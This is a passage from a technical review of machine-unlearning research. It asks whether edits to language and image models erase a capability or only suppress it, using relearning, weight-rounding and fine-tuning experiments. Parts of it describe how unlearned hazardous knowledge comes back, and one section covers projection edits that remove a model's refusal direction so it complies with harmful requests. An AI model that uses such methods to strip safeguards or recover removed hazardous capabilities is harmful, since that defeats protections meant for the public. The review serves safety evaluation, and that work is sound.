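For a pre-trained model such as CLIP, the retrained reference is hard to produce because someone would have to repeat the pre-training without the task's images. The usefulness of the comparison also depends on the task. In the smallest CLIP model, Ilharco and colleagues found that accuracy after negation ranged from 7.7% on one of the eight tasks to 50.7% on another. A relearning test on the second task would begin with much of the ability still showing in the output, so a quick return to full accuracy would reveal little about whether the model also retained some ability that its output no longer showed.

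## Recovery experiments in language models

Recovery experiments on language models rarely involve subtraction. Most test gradient-based unlearning, which trains the model against the forget set. Gradient ascent is the closest of these methods to subtraction, and its results apply best when the edit is small and the first-order approximation holds. They are less informative when gradient ascent badly damages the model, because an experimenter using subtraction would have stopped at a smaller λ. The same tests can be run on a model edited by subtraction.

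### Training on some facts and testing others

If a model answers questions about forgotten facts after being retrained on them, it may have learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by splitting the facts randomly into two groups, T and V. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on T, and tested it only on V. If the facts in V cannot be inferred from those in T, a high score on V must come from information left in the weights.

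The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been the other year, the final weights would then have differed only by the randomness of training.

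Deeb and Roger used a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. It had learned three of their four sets of facts in pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and hazardous knowledge. In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. They tested gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set), training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts internal activations. They measured

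recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

When retained accuracy fell by at most 5%, the recovery rate on pre-trained facts was at least 88% for every method. This rate somewhat overstates recovery because guessing gives a score of about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

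The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for random names, then used three unlearning methods to try to remove them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Since the original model can't score above 100%, those two edited models scored below 35% after retraining. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. These scores have a sampling error of up to 5.5 points, so the test can't distinguish either edited model from one that never knew the facts.

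That result looks like erasure, but Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on T might not uncover V if the edit hides each fact in a different part of the model. They therefore checked the test on a model in which they had deliberately hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%.

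For negation, the contrast between pre-trained and fine-tuned facts matters more than any single score. Gradient difference, the method most like subtraction, left pre-trained facts recoverable but not the fine-tuned birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that experiments on fine-tuned facts may therefore overestimate a method's robustness. This warning also applies to negation experiments on TOFU, which test facts learned in fine-tuning.

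### Recovering a word that retraining leaves out

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with words instead of facts in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then retrained it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every question that mentioned one chosen book by each. After brief unlearning, the retrained model produced the missing titles more than 70% of the time. The rate was lower after longer unlearning and when retraining went past 40 steps.

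A smaller experiment suggests that retraining a model on part of an unlearned phrase can bring back the rest. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on lists of common names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They made the model unlearn lists of male names until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair after this retraining.

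| Retraining steps | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Unlearning made both names less likely but apparently left the association between them in place. As retraining made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" also became more likely, although the model saw no example of it. The column for a single appearance is a rough control. When the pair had appeared only once, the same retraining never brought it back, so the retraining text alone didn't teach the model the pair.

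Recovery also depended on the choice of text. English text ending in "Anthony" always restored the pair, while lists of female names restored it 20% of the time and gibberish 9%.

Hu and colleagues' results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. A language model graded answers to hazardous questions from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining on public text without direct answers. Hu and colleagues didn't also retrain a model that had never learned the material, so some of the increase could have come from the public text.

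### A score that falls to zero and returns

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, studied what happens when removal requests accumulate. In one test, they used gradient ascent to carry out 100 requests on Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters. The forget set contained computer code and abstracts of scientific papers. They then tried several ways of recovering the lost performance.

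| Yi-6B | Accuracy on the forget set, % |
|---|---|
| Original model | 78.90 |
| After unlearning | 0.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.00 |
| Five forgotten examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.03 |
| Retraining on the forget set | 78.21 |

Anyone who tried only prompts and rounding would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Recovery after retraining on the forget set is weak evidence that the knowledge remained, because the retraining could have taught the material again. Xu and colleagues therefore also retrained the model on the retain set and on unrelated text. The next table gives accuracy on the forget set after retraining on each kind of text, and the amount of text used as a share of the forget set's size.

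| Amount of text | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model the forgotten abstracts and code, so most of the recovered accuracy must have come from something still in the weights. That could be general ability more than memory of those texts. In a similar run with slightly smaller training steps, accuracy on the retain set also collapsed, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and retraining on the forget set brought it back to 65.0%. A model that had never seen the forgotten abstracts and code could presumably process others like them. The experiment needs such a model for comparison to show how much of the 78.21% depends on having learned the forget set.

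Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining, on no more text than the forget set contains, restores almost all of the original score on the forget set. It is catastrophic if the score on the retain set also collapses. After a single unlearning request, forgetting was usually reversible and not catastrophic. The table shows three runs with many requests, giving accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining.

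| Method on Yi-6B | Forget set, % | Retain set, % | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Gradient ascent, steps six times as large | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | Irreversible, catastrophic |
| Updates to selected weights only | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 | Seemingly irreversible, not catastrophic |

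Irreversible forgetting in this sense isn't the same as erasure. In the second run, the network also lost its ability on the retain set and didn't regain it, so it would probably have been slow to learn anything. The third run is closer to what unlearning is meant to achieve, though it still lost 14 points on the retain set. Its retraining used only unrelated text, whereas in the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the performance. So Xu and colleagues are right to call this result only "seemingly" irreversible.

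They also measured how far unlearning had moved each layer's average activations along the two main directions of variation in the original model. On the forget set, the average distance over all layers was about 12 in the first run and 133 in the second. Retraining reduced it to about 1 in the first run but only to 105 in the second. The model with the larger shift recovered less, much as models in Ataee and Triantafillou's experiment recovered least after the most destructive edits.

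### When rounding the weights is enough

In other experiments, rounding alone did bring back much of the forgotten knowledge. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, a step called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, quantized models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how well the models' answers about the forgotten news articles matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

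| | Full precision | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retrained reference | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent with outputs on the retain set kept close to the original's | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two versions of gradient ascent that protected the retain set scored below the retrained reference, so they seemed to have removed the knowledge. At 4 bits, they scored nearly as high as the quantized original. Across both datasets, methods with this protection kept an average of 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

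Recovery after simple rounding is unusually good evidence of suppression, because rounding uses no text and so can't teach the model anything. Zhang and colleagues also rounded the retrained reference, which gained only 3 points.

Their explanation starts from the size of the weight changes. For a group of weights w stored with N bits,

step = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of the step. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values become 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they become about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of it survives. Methods that protect the retain set tend to change the weights very little, and 4-bit rounding may make the edited model almost identical to the quantized original. As this account predicts, 8-bit rounding hardly affected the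 scores. The 4-bit version also recovered knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. After gradient ascent with training on the retain set, the score for retained knowledge rose from 34.2 to 47.7, close to the quantized original's 48.2.

However, rounding doesn't cancel every small change. If each change is a twenty-fifth of a step and the weights are evenly spread, about one weight in 25 crosses a rounding threshold and moves by a whole step, so the average change stays the same. Rounding presumably restores knowledge only if the forgetting depends on a pattern of small changes that is disrupted when only some of the weights move.

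Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by unlearning with larger steps in the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With gradient ascent and training on the retain set, rounding had raised the score on the Harry Potter books from 2.9 to 33.7. With the larger steps, rounding raised it only from 0.3 to 4.8. But the larger steps also lowered the model's score on general trivia from 6.7 to 0.

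Large weight changes could also explain why rounding restored nothing in Yi-6B. Xu and colleagues had applied gradient ascent for 100 requests without protecting other knowledge, which may have moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse the edit. Unprotected gradient ascent was also an exception to the recovery Zhang and colleagues found, with a score that stayed at zero after rounding. Rounding also restored nothing in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers after 100 epochs of unlearning. Counting the weights that round to the same value before and after unlearning would test this explanation directly.

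By this account, rounding a model's weights to 4 bits might reverse negation. The CLIP task vectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiments were about 0.5% as long as the vector of all the model's weights. If the largest weight in a group is four times the typical one, the 4-bit step is half a typical weight, and subtracting such a task vector changes a typical weight by about 1% of a step. This is a rough estimate, since task vectors don't change all weights equally. Anyone with a negated model could test the idea by rounding its weights and checking whether the capability returns, without any training.

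### How relearning one task restores another

Rounding may undo an edit by cancelling small weight changes, but that can't explain why retraining on one group of facts restores another. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set. Retraining on any part of the set would remove that mechanism and so restore the rest.

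A network with three weights shows how this could work. Its output is s·a on task A and s·b on task B, and all three weights start at 1. Lowering s to 0 to unlearn both tasks makes both outputs 0. If the network is then retrained on B alone, the first step raises s and leaves b unchanged, because changing b has no effect while s is 0. Raising s also restores the output on A.

Layered unlearning is meant to prevent this by removing the tasks in stages. It first removes A while preserving B, so it has to lower a to 0 and leave s unchanged. It then removes both, for example by lowering s. Retraining on B afterward restores s, but a is still 0, so A stays suppressed.

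Qian and colleagues tried both kinds of unlearning on two small tasks. In the first, a classifier separates clusters of points on a plane from a uniform background, using 144 fixed features that each respond to points near one spot. Some clusters belong to A, some to B, and the rest to a retain set. Unlearning teaches the classifier to label points in A and B as background. In the second, a one-layer transformer predicts the next letter in sequences of a, b and r. The letter after a or b is usually r. Here A is to predict what follows a, and B is to predict what follows b. Unlearning teaches the model to give all three letters equal probability after a or b. The table shows accuracy on A.

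| | Points on a plane | Letter sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary unlearning, then relearning B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Layered unlearning | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Layered unlearning, then relearning B | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The two kinds of unlearning gave almost the same scores on A until the models relearned B. Layering gave protection in both directions for the letters, but in only one direction for the points on a plane, where relearning A still restored B to 0.96.

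These results fit the idea of a shared inhibitor, but ordinary generalisation from B to A could more simply explain some of the recovery. In the letter task, a and b follow the same rule, so a model that had never learned A might partly infer it from training on B. In the classification task, clusters of A and B can lie close together and activate the same features. When Qian and colleagues put the two tasks' clusters in separate regions, much less of A returned. Training a model without A and then teaching it B would measure how much of the recovery comes from generalisation.

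Plain negation resembles ordinary unlearning here because it subtracts one vector for the whole forget set. In Cai and colleagues' TOFU experiment, subtracting that vector also hurt answers about authors outside that set. Retraining on a few of the removed authors might therefore restore answers about some of the others.

### When the test teaches the answers

The main objection to recovery experiments is that they may teach the knowledge they are supposed to uncover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU and so had never seen its invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 authors, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the new questions improved significantly, although it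 had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover.

The questions must therefore contain patterns that help the model answer other questions. For example, correct options might be worded differently from wrong ones, or the model might have become better at answering with a letter. There were ten questions per author, so some of the gain could also be ordinary learning if the same author appeared in both the training and test questions. An experimenter who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake any of these effects for recovered knowledge.

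The same doubt applies to prompts. Earlier researchers had optimised a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on a set of about 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that the string could hold about 1,500 bits, and that specifying the answers would take about 1,430. The string therefore had room for the answers, but the researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have stored answers to the rest.

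The objection is also weak when retraining uses very little data. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.9%. Retraining on five examples from the retain set raised accuracy to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, though they could restore the model's ability to answer in the expected format.

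Feng and colleagues' second concern is format. They scored multiple-choice answers by the probability of the correct letter and, separately, by the probability of the answer's full text. After retraining, the unlearned models tended to recover the original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially after NPO. With an optimised prompt, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Hu and colleagues similarly found that models unlearned with RMU easily relearned multiple-choice questions but not sentence completion. Recovery also usually took fewer examples when retraining used the same format as unlearning.

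This makes both positive and negative results harder to interpret. A model may choose the right letter without being able to state the fact, and a model that fails in one format may succeed in another. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators add as little information as possible, report how much they add, and test several formats.

### Independent facts, controls and learning curves

One reply to the objection is to test facts that can't be inferred from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger do this with random birthdays, since one person's birth year can't be inferred from another's. Independence is harder to guarantee for real facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies similar sentence structure as a hidden cause of recovery, so even texts on unrelated subjects may not be independent enough for this test.

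Another reply is to put a model that never learned the material through the same retraining. Its improvement measures how much a model learns from the retraining alone, and any further improvement in the edited model must come from elsewhere. With this control, researchers can even retrain on the forget set itself. Siddiqui and colleagues included this control in their image experiments, so they could attribute the returning accuracy to the edited weights. In Deeb and Roger's test of birthdays, the control reached 31.2%, so they could rule out that retraining had taught the model most of the answers.

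Measuring performance throughout retraining helps because two models can reach the same final score at very different speeds. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots learning curves for a Llama 2 model retrained on forgotten TOFU authors and includes a retrained reference. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" recovered rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed recovery but didn't match the reference. The curves show each model's gain from its starting score, which may exaggerate early recovery in a model that started below the reference. Even so, the comparison is close to the relearning ratio, since the unlearned model and the reference learn from the same text.

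Recovery curves are less informative without a control. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) retrained models on data similar to the forget set but distinct from it. For most unlearning methods, accuracy rose from below 0.40 to about 0.50 in five epochs (guessing would score 0.35). The paper concludes that these methods only mask knowledge, but Feng and colleagues found that a model with nothing to recover also improved on new questions.

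*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600, and 9 after 1,000. The model recovered little, but only a control could show whether those nine answers came from remaining knowledge.

Researchers still publish tests that are fully open to the objection. For example, *BLADE* (2026) retrains unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch and reports scores before and after, but that comparison has no control. The next table compares the experiments by the three standards.

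| Experiment | Tests material not used in retraining | Control that never learned the material | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, random birthdays | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deeb and Roger, pre-trained facts | Yes | No | No |
| Hu and colleagues, invented authors | Yes | No | Partly |
| Xu and colleagues, Yi-6B | In some runs | No | By amount of text |
| Qian and colleagues, small tasks | Yes, but related | No | No |
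| *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Unlearning That Lasts* | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* | Yes, but similar | No | Yes |
| *BLADE* | No | No | No |

None of these experiments meets all three standards. The birthday experiment and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* come closest, because their controls measure what the model learns from the retraining itself. Zhang and colleagues' rounding test doesn't retrain the edited model, so it needs neither held-out facts nor a learning curve, and it includes a retrained model as a reference. Together, these three experiments are strong evidence that many gradient-based edits suppress knowledge. The birthday experiment also shows that this isn't true of every edit, since two methods left the model scoring about as low as the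 control.

All three experiments removed material that researchers had added by fine-tuning, because that makes a control practical. Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of 88% or more for knowledge from pre-training are strong evidence, but they lack a control. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that retraining may have supplied part of the recovered accuracy, though probably not most of it for facts as unrelated as the years of different events.

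Random birthdays would also suit a test of negation. Fine-tuning a model on the birthdays and subtracting the resulting task vector would only restore the original weights. The experimenter could instead mix the birthdays into a long run of training on ordinary text, fine-tune the model on the birthdays again, and subtract only the weight change from the fine-tuning. A copy trained on the ordinary text alone would be the control. The experimenter could then retrain both models on four fifths of the birthdays and test them on the rest at several points during training, which would meet all three standards.

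## Behaviour that returns while the weight edit stays in place

Most recovery experiments compare a model's scores before and after retraining, without checking what retraining does to the edit. Retraining might return the weights to their values before the edit, or it might restore the behaviour through other weight changes. To find out which, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on ordinary data, and compared the weights at each stage (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*). They didn't subtract a task vector, so their results apply to negation only by analogy.

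### How a projection edit works

Each layer of a language model adds vectors to a running total that later layers read. If a weight matrix W receives the input z, it adds Wz. Some behaviours depend on how far the total points along a particular direction d, a vector of length 1. A projection edit replaces W with

W − ddᵀW

The row dᵀW determines how much W adds along d. Because dᵀd = 1, multiplying the edited matrix by dᵀ gives dᵀW − dᵀW = 0, so the matrix can no longer add anything along d, whatever its input. For example, if d is (1, 0) and W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the edit sets the first row to zero and keeps the second. Hatami and colleagues' edit instead weakens a layer's response to a direction in its input.

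A task vector τ contains only what fine-tuning changed, but a projection edit removes everything the weight matrix W adds along a direction d, including what came from pre-training. Applying the projection again has no further effect, whereas subtracting τ twice moves the weights twice as far. Anyone with a copy of τ can reverse the subtraction by adding it back, but knowing d isn't enough to reconstruct the deleted dᵀW.

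Glass and colleagues used projection to stop models from refusing harmful requests. They removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models and reduced it by varying amounts in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. In separate copies of the models, they strengthened a direction associated with short answers, using W + a·ddᵀW with a positive a.

### What later training did to the behaviour

The edited models then went through one of two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 questions and answers from OpenOrca, a general-purpose dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The other kind was reinforcement learning on different prompts, with a separate model scoring each answer and giving harmful ones low marks. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the edit's effect remained:

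preservation = (score before edit − score after training) / (score before edit − score after edit)

Preservation is 1 if the edit's effect is intact and 0 if the behaviour is back to its original level. Llama-3-8B refused 98% of harmful requests before the edit, 4% after it and 45% after supervised fine-tuning, so preservation was (98 − 45)/(98 − 4), or 0.56. The table gives the results for supervised fine-tuning. Answer length is in tokens, for questions that asked for a brief answer.

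| | Refusals, %: original | Edited | Fine-tuned | Length: original | Edited | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 82 | 53 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 170 | 85 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 130 | 76 | 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 31 | 17 | 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 127 | 72 | 128 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after fine-tuning. It still had some effect in SOLAR, where the edited copy's refusal rate reached only 62%, while the same fine-tuning raised an unedited copy's rate from 60% to 79%. The edit seems to have lost all of its effect only when the edited copy's 62% is compared with the unedited copy's 60% before fine-tuning.

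After reinforcement learning, the refusal edit had lost only 2% of its effect. Glass and colleagues don't treat this as a comparison of training methods, because the data and settings also differed, including a learning rate ten times smaller. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, so a model that hardly ever refuses produces few refusals for the scorer to reward.

The brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning, but this ranged from −3% in SOLAR to 122% in Llama-3-8B, whose answers became even shorter. Qwen's low figure of 29% reflects a change of only ten tokens. Glass and colleagues give no answer lengths for unedited models after the same fine-tuning, so SOLAR may simply have learned to match the length of OpenOrca's answers. After reinforcement learning, the edit kept 103% of its effect on average. Answers from unedited models averaged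 96 tokens after the same reinforcement learning, compared with 59 for the edited models, so the edit was responsible for most of the brevity.

All this training updated every weight. Methods that instead train small added matrices use less compute and may disturb an edit less. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined edits that insert new facts and found an average loss of 38% after full fine-tuning and 29% after LoRA, the most common of these methods.

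### How much of the weight edit came back

Glass and colleagues' main measure for the weights compares the length of dᵀW at each stage:

restored share = (‖dᵀW(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖dᵀW(original)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖)

The restored share averaged 0.4% over all 20 runs. For refusal after supervised fine-tuning, it averaged 1.0%, with a maximum of 1.9%. It did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour had returned (r = 0.23, p = 0.32).

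A second measure asks how far training moved the weights straight back. With E for the change made by the edit and U for the change made by later training,

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the dot product of the two changes. Reversal averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. In the six Llama runs with full removal of the refusal direction, the cosine similarity between the new weights along d and the deleted ones averaged 0.071, an angle of about 86 degrees. Training had not left d alone, however. It changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction.

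Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour came back through other pathways. Their measurements do show that training didn't rebuild the old weights, but the recovered refusals could still depend on d. Suppose a matrix has 2,500 inputs, all equal to 1 on harmful requests, and originally only the first input had a non-zero weight along d, equal to 1. Projection would reduce the output along d from 1 to 0. Gradient descent towards the old output would then raise all 2,500 weights equally, to 0.0004 each, which brings the output back to 1. Yet the restored share is only 2%, reversal is 0.04%, and the cosine with the old weights is 0.02. This example is extreme, but it shows that small weight changes spread over many inputs can restore the whole signal along d.

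Applying the same projection again after fine-tuning would help settle this. Refusals would still depend on d if they disappeared a second time. Glass and colleagues predict that refusals no longer depend on d, but they didn't run the test.

### Surviving circuits or new learning

Glass and colleagues also leave open whether fine-tuning reused existing circuits or built new ones. The edited model may still recognise harmful requests and be able to phrase a refusal, in which case fine-tuning only has to reconnect the two abilities. Or it may have learned to refuse anew from the roughly 260 refusals in the training data.

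That number could be enough. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned language models that had only been pre-trained, using 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. When the refusals took the usual form, a statement followed by a reason, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B complied with at most 2% of harmful requests. But a fifth of their examples were refusals, compared with about one in a thousand in OpenOrca. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 others substantially reduced harmful answers. Glass and colleagues' data had fewer refusals, and they made up a much smaller share of the examples, so it is harder to attribute the whole recovery to new learning.

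Relearning can also take much less data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored the safety behaviour of fine-tuned models with a single safety example. One example could hardly teach a model which requests are harmful, so most of the mechanism behind that behaviour must have survived. But those models had lost their safety behaviour through fine-tuning, and a projection edit may damage a model differently.

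An experimenter could test whether the edited models relearned refusal from the data by repeating the supervised fine-tuning with every refusal filtered out. If the models still began to refuse again, they could not have learned it from the data. If they didn't, the refusal circuits might still have survived, because a model might need a few examples to reconnect them. The experimenter could then add refusals back gradually and compare how many examples the edited models need before they refuse with the number needed by a model that had never learned to refuse.

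In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran the filtered version with image generators. They used seven methods to make Stable Diffusion forget 100 celebrities, then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. They used a face classifier to measure how often the model produced the forgotten people again.

| Method | After unlearning, % | After fine-tuning on other people, % |
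|---|---|---|
| ESD (trains the model to ignore the name) | 14.4 | 95.0 |
| EraseDiff (also trains the model) | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| MACE (calculates new weights, then trains) | 4.2 | 39.1 |
| UCE (only calculates new weights) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Pictures of other people can't teach a model what the forgotten people look like, so that information had survived under the first three methods. UCE is the most similar to a projection edit because it calculates the new weights directly, and the faces hardly returned under UCE. By analogy, the refusals in OpenOrca may have mattered a good deal in Glass and colleagues' experiment. UCE's result doesn't establish erasure either, since a few pictures of a forgotten celebrity might still restore that person's face quickly.

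### Where a relearned ability ends up

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez tracked where a concept reappeared in a model after being removed. They trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations, then deleted the half of the neurons most closely associated with place names. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining on the same task raised it to 0.915.

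The concept had moved from the last layer towards the middle of the model. Before the deletion, the last layer had the largest share of neurons strongly associated with places, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and a middle layer had the largest, at 20%. The neurons that became associated with places had often responded to related words before. One had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

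This result is better evidence of where relearning happens than of how much knowledge survived. The models had originally learned the task in three epochs, so recovering it in two is not much faster, and Lo and colleagues did not compare them with a model that had never learned the task. Their choice of neurons is also questionable, because in DistilGPT2 deleting the selected half lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

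Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, more precisely located a new route by which behaviour can return. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice also makes it give harmful answers on other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified 20 features in layer 20 that controlled this side effect and penalised any increase in them during training. With a strong penalty, harmful answers fell from 40% to 2.8% after one epoch, but they gradually returned with more training.

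The harmful answers returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the penalised one, so the model did not need to change later layers to bypass the penalty. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's eliminated the harmful answers, so the signal was already present at that layer. The researchers then found other features there that could also produce the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept it consistently lower. This is good evidence of rerouting, although the bad advice in the training data kept pushing the model towards the behaviour.

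Training can also deliberately build backup mechanisms for a behaviour. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to keep refusing when known refusal directions were removed. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions identified during training raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. Removing one direction can therefore disable refusal in one model but barely affect it in another that behaves the same way.

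Retraining sometimes restores a model's original mechanism instead of creating a new one. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) disrupted a model's ability to choose a year later than a given one by training it on corrupted data, then retrained it on clean data. The original circuit formed again, and one of its attention heads (units that move information between words) regained its old pattern. Because fine-tuning caused the damage, this case may resemble negation more closely than deleting neurons or directions does.

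### Compensation before any retraining

Models sometimes compensate for a removed component immediately, without further training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that a later layer seemed to take over the function of a removed attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

GPT-2 small has a well-studied circuit for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three attention heads that mainly supply the name. The model's preference for the right name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. They also prove that a completely dormant backup cannot always be distinguished from an irrelevant component by measuring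 components one at a time in the intact model. Mapping a circuit before an edit may therefore miss components that later training could use.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied models judging statements true or false, where one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect. They varied this signal from full strength through zero to its opposite, rather than only deleting it. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal had weakened enough. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. Such a component already pushes against the answer in the intact model, and it pushes less when the signal weakens, which looks like repair.

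On either account, other components limit the damage from a removal. They evidently couldn't preserve refusal in Glass and colleagues' models, where the refusal rate fell from 90% to 6% immediately after the edit. But gradient descent may still be able to strengthen a component that is too weak to preserve a behaviour.

### Following a subtracted task vector

The same measurement is easy to make after negation. The edit is E = −λτ, so

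reversal = ⟨U, τ⟩ / (λ‖τ‖²)

There is some reason to expect higher values after subtracting a task vector than after projection. Projection removes all of a matrix's output along d, while Glass and colleagues' training changed the weights along a typical direction by only 0.55% of their original size, so that training could hardly have rebuilt what the edit deleted. Zeng and colleagues' CLIP task vectors were about that small relative to the full set of weights, so ordinary fine-tuning might change the weights enough to cancel one.

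Even then, the amount of reversal wouldn't distinguish suppression from erasure. In the matrix with 2,500 inputs, the signal returns completely with 0.04% of the edit reversed, so a capability can return while the edit stays almost intact. In the earlier network with two weights, u and a, relearning the task from the suppressed version raises a from 0 to 0.84, reversing 84% of the edit. The erased version has to learn the task from scratch, yet doing so reverses more than 99% of the edit, because the weights can only recover by moving back along the line of the subtraction.

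## How much harder recovery becomes with other ways of removing a capability

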